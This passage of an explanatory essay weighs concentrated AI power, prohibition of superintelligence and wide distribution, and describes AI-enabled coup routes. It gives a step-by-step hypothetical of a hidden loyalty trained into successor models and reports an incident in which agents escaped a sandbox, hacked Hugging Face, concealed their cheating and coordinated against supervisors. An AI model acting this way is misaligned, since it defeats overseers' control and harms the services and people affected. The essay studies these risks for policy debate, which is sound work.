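# Concentrated AI power, bans on superintelligence, and the case for distributing AI widely

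## What is feared and what the terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) can already write software, create realistic images and answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science. Several of the companies that build it want to make systems that outperform people at almost every kind of mental work. That ambition raises two fears. One is that a company, a government or a single ruler will use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. The other is that people will lose control of the systems themselves. Some of those who hold these fears want a legal ban on the most advanced systems, some want only a few trusted bodies to have them, and some want them spread so widely that nobody can dominate. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use terms such as "existential threat" and "concentration" to mean quite different things.

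### The technology

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it in almost these words in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that treats AI as a question of national security. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use a slightly stricter definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, requiring that AI surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt.

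Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence, but would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence. AI systems help with AI research, the research yields systems that are better at AI research, and the cycle repeats, perhaps fast enough to be called an "intelligence explosion". They call the future pace highly uncertain, and they note the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. If the cycle runs fast, a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position.

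Frontier AI is the everyday name for the most capable general models at a given time, and for the companies that build them. The term has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects several, based on how a model compares with the best of its day, whether it could endanger public safety, or, in some laws, how much computation went into training it. A rule that covers only models near the current best will stop covering a dangerous model as soon as better ones appear, even though the older model is still just as dangerous.

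Compute means the chips and processing needed to train and run AI. Researchers measure training compute in floating point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs. Lawmakers like this measure because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors may be able to find. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is lower than the compute used to train some models people already use. The limit would also need revision over time, because better algorithms and data produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

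DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training that largely determine its output for a given input. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and change the model. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from open source, which also requires releasing components such as source code and training data under terms that let people freely use and alter them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can open a closed model later but can never close one it has opened.

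### The policies

A prohibition is a legal ban on building some class of AI, either permanently or until stated conditions hold. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the first signatories were a mixed group, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". It does not specify who would judge that consensus or enforce the ban.

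A pause is a halt to some AI development that is meant to be temporary. A single company or country can pause, and no law is needed. In practice, pauses and bans overlap, since a ban with conditions for lifting it is also formally temporary. Scher and colleagues expect that their ban might last for decades.

Nonproliferation, a policy modeled on nuclear arms control, lets some actors hold a dangerous capability and stops others from getting it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They propose tracking high-end chips, guarding model weights against theft, and giving AI companies incentives to detect and block malicious use.

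Wide distribution means putting powerful AI within reach of many people, firms and states, whether by open release, low-cost access or deliberate sharing. Advocates often call this "democratising" AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four aims behind the word, which are to widen who uses AI, who takes part in developing it, who shares in the profits, and who has a say in how society governs it. These aims can conflict. If the public had a say and chose to restrict some kinds of model, fewer people could take part in developing them. People can also benefit from an AI system without having access to it. A tool for discovering drugs can also be used to find toxins, so Seger and colleagues suggest that an authorised user might run it on everyone's behalf and share the medicines.

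### Threats to humanity and threats to a state

The phrase "existential threat" causes more confusion than any other in this debate. In one sense, it means a threat to humanity. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose their influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it. They hold that anyone claiming an existential threat must show that AI could cause a terrible disaster and explain why recovery would fail.

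Most proponents of a ban worry about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Many specialists take this seriously. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. The survey records opinions, and nobody has a way to measure the actual probability.

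In the other sense, the threat is to a particular state, whose independence or government a rival might end even if humanity as a whole comes through unharmed. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could do this by stripping a state of its nuclear deterrent, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by giving its rival an impenetrable missile defence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a study of the race to superintelligence, warns that deploying such AI "could be perceived as an existential threat" by states outside the deployer's alliances. Whether that perception would be justified is a separate question. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such attacks on a deterrent, but they answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch their own weapons.

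Hendrycks and colleagues cover both senses. A state that loses control of its AI endangers every state, including itself, while one that keeps control of a highly capable AI threatens the survival of its peers. Making a superintelligence obey its owner more reliably therefore lowers the risk that the machine itself poses to humanity, but it also makes the owner a greater threat to its rivals.

A measure can therefore lower one threat while it raises the other. Suppose that the United States alone halted frontier development. Humanity would gain a little time for safety research, and American firms would stop adding to the danger. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, after which the United States would face a rival with the lead. (They add that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence, so the lead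 might or might not prove fatal.)

If the United States races instead, it lowers its chance of being second, which is the threat to the state. But it also has less time for testing, and both it and its competitors have a reason to loosen their rules, so the chance that somebody loses control goes up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that racing would even give a country the safety it seeks, since at most one party can win and the race could set off a war. The two aims still conflict, because a government that fears subjugation may race anyway.

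### What exactly is concentrated

Concentration of power means that a few people or institutions can impose their will and others can no longer check them. With AI, it helps to ask separately who builds frontier models, who may use them, and who can direct or modify them, because the answers often differ for the same model.

Only a few firms build leading AI systems, because chips and expertise are expensive, but use has spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use these systems every week, though they think adoption remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds the same pattern in earlier waves of computing, from the personal computer to the mobile phone, where access spread quickly while production stayed with a handful of firms.

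Many people can use an AI model while a single owner holds all the power to direct it. Suppose a model has a billion users and one owner. Each user is free to use it for their own purposes, but it runs on the owner's machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer in that position can do: monitor usage, limit it, revoke access, change the safeguards, or discontinue the model. The owner can also retrain the model to answer differently, which affects all billion users at once. Users can do none of this, and adding more users only increases the number of people the owner's decisions affect.

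Publishing the weights changes this. Anyone who downloads a copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards, connect it to other software and pass it on, and the developer cannot stop them or even know they have done so. The ability to build models remains concentrated, though, since most of these people depend on the developer for the next version. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest models take substantial compute and technical skill to run and adapt, so mainly well-resourced groups can modify them.

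| | Who builds it | Who may use it | Who can direct or modify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that a company hosts | One company | Anyone the company admits | The company |
| Open-weight model | One company | Anyone with enough compute, or a service that runs it | Anyone with enough compute and skill |
| Secret government model | One state and its contractors | Selected officials | The same government |

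The last column is accurate only if security is good enough to prevent leaks. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model only to researchers and others whose requests it approved. Seger and colleagues report that somebody leaked them within a week, after which anyone could download them.

The distinction matters for arguments about distribution because cheap subscriptions for every citizen would spread the benefits of AI without changing the number of people who direct it. Anyone who recommends distribution as a check on power has to show that it spreads the ability to build, direct or modify AI.

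### The difficulty that every position faces

If each holder of a dangerous model independently had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, through malice or carelessness, the yearly risk with one holder would be 1%. With a hundred holders, the risk of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real holders are not independent, and many would use their models to protect themselves and others, so the calculation illustrates only that more holders add risk, not how much. How far protection can offset the added risk depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it.

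Tse and colleagues describe how one malicious person can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and circulate the altered copy to many others. They also describe accidents, in which ordinary retraining on harmless data weakens the safeguards, or a flaw in a popular model carries over to everything built on it. A repair reaches only those who choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and a release can't be recalled. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

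When only a few hold an AI model, a terrorist or a careless amateur is less likely to get hold of it. But each holder is then far more powerful than anyone who has nothing comparable, and restricting access does nothing to restrain the holders. Hendrycks and colleagues favour strict limits on access, but they also warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

A ban on superintelligence would keep everyone from holding it only if it bound everyone. Scher and colleagues expect that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would fail within a couple of years, when the next country caught up. Enforcing a ban globally would mean locating the world's AI chips, inspecting the places that house them, restricting some kinds of research and, if persuasion and sanctions failed, disrupting the projects of those who refused to comply. This would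 require a great deal of power, which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement initially gives to a council of two members, the United States and China. They concede that the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but judge that the present course leaves more of them open.

There are three main positions on this difficulty. Supporters of prohibition believe nobody should build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. Supporters of concentrated control want a few capable and accountable bodies to have the most dangerous systems, and governments to keep those systems from everyone else. Supporters of wide distribution want many people, firms and countries to be able to run, study and change powerful models, so that no single holder can dominate the rest.

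## How control of advanced AI could become control of a country

Power has stayed divided partly because rulers need other people. A president who wants to jail his opponents needs clerks to draw up the lists, police to make the arrests and guards to hold the prisoners, and any of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) find this dependence under every kind of government. Democracies rely on most citizens paying their taxes and obeying the law without force. Totalitarian states still need people to staff their security services, and if a government treats those people or their families too badly, they may not defend it.

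A regime's dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers is a weak restraint. Soldiers have fired on crowds, and officials have organised massacres. But it sets an outer limit, because a regime that ruins the people it depends on eventually ruins itself. AI that could do these people's work would remove that limit. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that autocrats today rely for repression on human agents who will go only so far in cruelty, while machines would have no such limit.

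*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much of today's division of power could be lost. Almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men are together worth over $1 trillion. But more than 2 billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of GDP.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

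The plotters of an ordinary coup must persuade enough officers to join them or stand aside, and anyone they approach might report them. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, begins with coups that involve no AI. The report he discusses, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let plotters avoid most of this recruiting.

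One way to turn control of AI into control of a country is to build AI that openly obeys an office-holder. A head of state could press for military and administrative systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal, and competition with other countries would give him an excuse to hurry. He would have little to hide, since the chain of command already leads to him. Even before machines can fight, ministries could use AI to watch the public, censor the press and identify opponents. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

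Another way to take control of a country is to train hidden loyalties into AI, so that it appears to serve its users and the law while it works for somebody else. A foreign intelligence service might try this, but Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. One compromised model can become a whole workforce of copies, and if it helps to train its successor, it can pass the loyalty on. The report cites experiments in which researchers produced "sleeper agents", models that conceal a behaviour until a trigger appears. Those researchers deliberately planted fairly simple behaviours, and did not show that a loyalty broad enough to make a model plan a coup could survive several generations of training.

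The remaining way is exclusive access, where a small group keeps the best systems to itself and uses them for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. An executive could justify the restriction on security grounds. If AI speeds up its own development, the withheld model could soon be far better than anything available to the public, the police or the courts. The group might use it to design weapons without employees who could blow the whistle, or to hack into autonomous weapons the army already owns. The group would not have to defeat the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed in their barracks.

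### A hidden loyalty, step by step

Suppose that the head of a leading AI company wants to take over the country in which it operates.

1. He obtains private use of the company's best model, without the refusals that customers meet and without any record of his requests. A law could require companies to log all use of unreleased models and could forbid any one person to switch off the safeguards.
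2. He orders the model to alter the training data of its successor so that the successor will favour him. Where people still do the research, some of them would have to help or might notice. Where AI does most of it, perhaps nobody would. Outside auditors could look for tampering if they had access to the data and the code.
3. The new model passes its safety tests because its loyalty affects its behaviour only in rare circumstances. Auditors would struggle to find a loyalty hidden by a system more capable than their own tools. Access to a rival company's best model would help them, since that model would not have the same compromised ancestor.
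4. The army and several ministries buy the model. Procurement law could demand independent suppliers for any system that can use force, so that one compromised supplier would control only some of the weapons.
5. Copies of the model come to advise generals, run drones and guard networks, and they help to train their own replacements. Repeated audits might still catch them, provided that the auditors do not rely on the same model.
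6. At a moment he has chosen, the systems cut communications, ground the aircraft of loyal units and detain the government. Law and audit are now of little use. Only forces that run on different AI, or on people, could resist.

The early steps are the easiest to block, but someone outside the company needs access to block them before there is any proof of wrongdoing. Publishing the model's weights would help somewhat because many more people could test it, though they still would not see the training data and could not be sure that the army was using the same version. Davidson and his co-authors favour similar safeguards, including audits for secret loyalties and access to strong AI for more than one branch of government.

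A safeguard also has to be hard for the people it restrains to remove. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people in authority might remove protections that become inconvenient. For example, a chief executive can rewrite company policy, and a head of state with a loyal legislature can rewrite procurement law. Rules are therefore more robust when the person enforcing them does not owe their job to the person under scrutiny.

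### Losing bargaining power without a coup

Citizens could also lose their influence over the state without anyone plotting against them. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also simply because institutions depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate action, and that we overlook it because nobody has seen a modern society whose institutions didn't need people.

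For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms therefore produce largely what working people want to buy. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less influence over what the economy produces unless they had other income.

A state that depends on taxes from workers benefits from educating them and keeping them productive, and it cannot entirely ignore their complaints. Kulveit and colleagues link the spread of public education and voting rights to states' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to make such investments.

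Oil states are the nearest precedent. Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, compares a society that runs on AI labour with a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxing its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite with oil money and needs little from anyone else. Drago builds on Rudolf Laine's argument that AI which replaces labour would both weaken society's incentive to care about people and make those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge. Drago and Laine (2025) later developed the idea in a series of essays under the same title.

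Taxing AI and paying everyone an income could prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would restore citizens' bargaining power. The payments would give the government leverage over citizens, who would already have lost their economic leverage over it. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of power relative disempowerment if people stay prosperous, and absolute disempowerment if AI systems outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

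Governments could also reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have more reason to evade a rule when the use it forbids is more valuable. A country that followed such rules alone might also fall behind others that did not. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

The comparison with oil states does not prove the process is inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. However, their votes count because officials and soldiers respect election results, and AI might replace those officials and soldiers too.

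*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, for leaving out the mechanisms that would drive them and for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption is questionable, since people who see their livelihoods disappearing may vote, strike or riot while they still have the power to interrupt that progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* does describe some mechanisms, such as competition between firms and between states, but it does not establish how fast they would work or whether they would overcome organised resistance.

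The loss of work on which the scenario depends also hasn't happened yet. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but he agrees that it was probably not yet displacing jobs when he wrote his essay. He expects this wave of automation to differ from earlier ones, when workers moved into new kinds of job, because AI would be good at the new jobs too. Economists reply that people can still trade with a more productive partner by specialising in what they do least badly. Amodei answers that if AI were thousands of times more productive, even tiny costs of doing business with humans could outweigh the gain, and wages could be very low.

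If the slow process did go far, it would also make a coup easier, because a general strike would put little pressure on a ruler who did not need the workers' labor.

### Governments and AI companies as risks

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he believed that within a year or two the world would face what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners across many fields. He acknowledged that this was not certain.

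He worries most about four ways someone could use such AI to seize or keep power. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat armies and follow individual citizens. Surveillance systems could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Personal AI assistants could draw on years of interaction with their users to influence their opinions, and an AI strategic adviser could plan how to combine the other three. Surveillance is the least speculative of these, since China already uses AI for it, including against the Uyghurs. His claim that AI could "essentially" brainwash many people has much weaker evidence behind it, such as the strong psychological effect that current chatbots have on some users.

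He ranks the possible culprits by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines advanced AI with autocratic government and a surveillance state. Democracies that lead in AI come second. Non-democratic countries that host large datacenters, which their governments could seize, come third, and AI companies come fourth.

Amodei wants democracies to have powerful AI for their defence, but he also thinks they could turn it on their own people. Their safeguards against this work partly because armies and intelligence services need many people to cooperate, whereas AI tools need only a few operators. He fears there could be too few "fingers on the button", with one person or a small group able to run a drone army. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might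 help oversee autonomous weapons. He also thinks existing law leaves gaps. The United States government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution. Until now it could not have sorted through them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

AI companies have large datacenters, the best knowledge of their own models and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would have to do to take over a country would be illegal or look very suspicious. Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is probably not enough to prevent such a takeover. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts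 of compute without accounting for it. The second promise would apply directly to the first step of the hidden-loyalty plot.

His position invites suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as an outside force when leaders like him choose to take part in it. These criticisms don't refute his account of the danger, and he speaks against his own interest when he names his industry as a threat. But there is more reason to doubt his decision to place AI companies last among the threats. Davidson and his co-authors think company leaders are the people best placed to plant hidden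 loyalties, and plotters who did so would use the state's infrastructure instead of building their own.

The 80,000 Hours article connects coups with the slower loss of bargaining power. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post summarising the article, Hadshar argues that automation could lower the value of human labour, give small groups large AI workforces and perhaps put one developer far ahead of the rest. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but is unsure how hard it is to solve. It advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. Hadshar also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works are not independent evidence.

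### How much has to go wrong

AI can make a coup easier even if it replaces only some of the accomplices, because a plot known to fewer people is less likely to be reported. Suppose that each person who learns of a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If 20 people know, it is about 82%. These figures are only illustrative, since real conspirators influence one another and choose their recruits with care.

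Plotters would still need more than software, because drones have to be built in factories and datacenters need electricity and repairs. AI may be able to do an official's desk work long before robots can do an infantryman's job. Until robots can replace them, technicians and soldiers could refuse to help.

How large a lead in AI plotters need depends on their method. Those who rely on exclusive access need AI much better than that of everyone who might resist them. A president whose army already has the weapons needs hardly any lead, only AI good enough to replace the people who might disobey him. Other companies and citizens could have equally good models and still be unable to stop his drones. Amodei raises a related problem with relying on a balance of power between countries, which is that several governments might hold one another in check while each represses its own people, who have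 no powerful AI to defend themselves with. Wide distribution would guard against this only if AI reached people and institutions inside each country and they could actually use it to resist.

Institutions would also have to fail, because in most of these scenarios legislators, courts, journalists and officers have months or years to notice that one person is gathering control. They might use that time well, since militaries usually test new weapons before relying on them, and none of the safeguards against a hidden loyalty requires a scientific breakthrough, except perhaps a reliable test for the loyalty itself. But in a later essay on AI policy, Amodei worries that the early steps governments are taking are at least a year behind the technology. Institutions would have even less time if AI capabilities improved very quickly.

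### Whether any human would be in charge

The coups described above would work only if the AI did what the plotter wanted. Many people who want to prohibit superintelligence think that nobody knows how to make such a system obey, and that a would-be dictator who relied on one would therefore lose power to it along with everyone else.

A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a coup would itself make loss of control more likely, because the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. The plotter wants to do without people because they might resist, but they might also notice if the AI had aims of its own. The commenter adds that if the AI did seize power and hand it to the plotter, this would be evidence that efforts to align AI with its operators' wishes were working.

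However, a coup may not require superintelligence. Software that reads everyone's messages and drones that fire on command could do great harm while remaining controllable. There may be a range of capability in which AI can replace the secret police and still obey one man. If the range is narrow, his rule might end when he or a competitor builds an AI that escapes control. If it is wide, or if he stops AI development once he has won, his rule could last. Nobody knows how wide it is, and research that makes more capable AI obedient would widen it. Kulveit and colleagues add that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did as it was told, because firms and governments might have less and less reason to serve them.

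Some remedies address both dangers. Auditing a model for a loyalty planted by a chief executive is much like auditing it for a goal it acquired by accident, since in either case the model might pass ordinary tests while pursuing an aim that its official overseers did not choose. But if a president orders AI that obeys only him, and gets it, a technical audit will find that the system works as he intended. Any objection then has to come from a court, a legislature or an army that can still refuse him.

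## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

People who want to prohibit superintelligence differ widely in politics and religion, but most of them rely on the same argument:

1. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.
2. Competition prevents any one company or country from stopping alone.
3. If somebody builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, people will not get a second try.
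4. Governments should therefore forbid everyone to build one until stated conditions hold.

### From danger to a ban

In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the Future of Life Institute (Hardin, 2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says scientists must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through the system's own aims or through somebody's malice. Cars and medicines would fail that test, but the argument also works if developers only have to estimate how often their systems will fail. A car maker can do this for its brakes, but no AI developer can do it for a system far more capable than any in existence. Supporters of a ban agree that engineers usually learn to control a machine by building it. This worries them because the first full test of any control method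 would take place on a real superintelligence.

The second step explains why they want a law instead of promises. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei has said he is "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries do the same. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office for a separate Sanders bill.

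If the two men mean what they say, they are in an assurance game. Each would rather stop together than race, and keeps going only because he expects the others to. A law that bound all of them would give them the assurance they lack, and they would have little reason to cheat. But if every company secretly prefers to keep building while the others stop, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a law would work only with inspections and penalties severe enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. No one can tell from public statements which game the companies are in, since a company that planned to cheat would also say it was willing to stop. An American law would also bind only those who build in America.

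The argument depends mostly on the third step. Regulators usually learn from accidents. After an aircraft crash, investigators find the cause and manufacturers change the design. That method fails if the first serious accident leaves nobody able to make the correction. Supporters expect this because a system that outperformed people at nearly all cognitive tasks would presumably also be better at foreseeing and defeating attempts to switch it off. The inference is plausible but not certain, since the system would still need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people supply today. If people could recover from a failure, governments could regulate superintelligence like other dangerous technologies, with licences and inspections.

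Even if all three steps hold, they support a ban only while nobody can control the technology. A permanent ban needs a further premise, such as that control will never be possible, or that nobody should have such a system even if it can be controlled.

### Denying the prize to a would-be ruler

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, is Sanders' partner on a bill to ban superintelligence. In Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Sanders puts more stress on the danger from humans and objects to leaving the future to a handful of technology "oligarchs".

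If a superintelligence does not obey its owner, everyone may lose control of the future, and if it does, its owner may gain a decisive strategic advantage and no longer need to listen to anyone. A ban would prevent both outcomes, so its supporters do not have to settle whether control is possible. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, thinks it is not. He argues in *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them, so a ruler who believed him would have no reason to want a superintelligence.

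The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. A superintelligence might obey a body that courts and legislatures could hold to account, or several rival groups might each have one. Supporters of a ban doubt that either arrangement would last, but they need to argue for that separately.

A ban on superintelligence would also do little to stop a coup that relied on less capable AI, such as obedient drones. A law to prevent that kind of coup would have to cover AI well below superintelligence, or restrict how governments use AI.

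### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement makes both scientific consensus and public buy-in conditions for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence, so opposition from either scientists or the public would keep it in place. Scientists must also agree that developers will build superintelligence safely, not just that someone could. Under the statement, governments should not lift the ban before these conditions are met, but nobody is committed to lifting it afterwards.

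Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Similarly, nobody may legally sell a new medicine until trials have shown that it is safe enough. But drug companies know which agency will decide and roughly what evidence it will want, and the statement doesn't specify either for superintelligence.

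The signatories were unusually varied. Besides AI scientists, Hardin lists Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security advisor. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The economist Daron Acemoğlu was one of five Nobel laureates. The list is good evidence that the idea can cross party lines, but weaker evidence about the technology, because most of these people have no special expertise in it. Several gave reasons that have little to do with extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, complained about chatbots that groom children and serve advertisements.

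The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development, while 73% wanted robust regulation. 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because the 95% who didn't support the status quo may include people who want only light regulation or have no opinion. The 64% figure is more relevant, since it matches the statement's first condition. But an advocacy group commissioned the poll, many respondents had probably thought little about the subject, and agreeing that something should wait is easier than accepting the prison sentences and higher costs that might come with enforcement.

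### Prohibition, pause and slower progress

The best-known earlier appeal was the pause letter of 2023. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk, Bengio and Russell, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. If the companies would not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The 2025 statement is narrower, because it lets developers keep improving their systems short of superintelligence, but it is also stricter, because the prohibition has no end date.

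*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) ask for less than either, calling only for slower development. Slowing down gives researchers more time to test each model before the next arrives, but it does not forbid any particular kind of AI. A person could support both texts and still want today's companies to build superintelligence eventually.

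The difference matters to supporters of prohibition because of the third step in their argument. If the danger is in crossing a point of no return, slower development helps only if developers use the extra time to learn how to control superintelligence, and stop if they fail. Supporters of a slower pace can answer that a law needs political support, and that governments are more likely to agree on modest measures now and build on them later.

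### The Hugging Face incident

The argument gained a concrete example in July 2026. OpenAI was running a safety exercise with AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks by themselves, in what it believed was an isolated environment. Over a thousand agents got around the environment's restrictions, and hundreds of them then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also reached four other publicly available services.

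METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined it. It concluded that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the exercise scored answers, and less a way to steal the answers.

On 3 September Sanders and Casar cited the incident when they announced their bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, says the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break restrictions without being told to, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It adds that Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. According to the office, all three companies had earlier promised to pause or halt development if the technology outran their safeguards,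 but had done nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

That last charge is too sweeping, since OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had suspended some of its training for two weeks in August. A supporter of the bill could still say that a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

The incident supports the first step of the argument for prohibition better than the third. It showed that a leading company could lose control of its agents during an exercise meant to make them safer, and that many copies of a model can cooperate in ways nobody planned. However, OpenAI found out, contained the agents and described what happened. Meta's model got onto the internet because someone misconfigured a test, and more careful engineering might prevent that kind of mistake. Supporters of a ban reply that people will keep making such mistakes while the systems become more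 capable. Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads the campaign group ControlAI, draws this lesson in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* and urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. His bill has five main parts.

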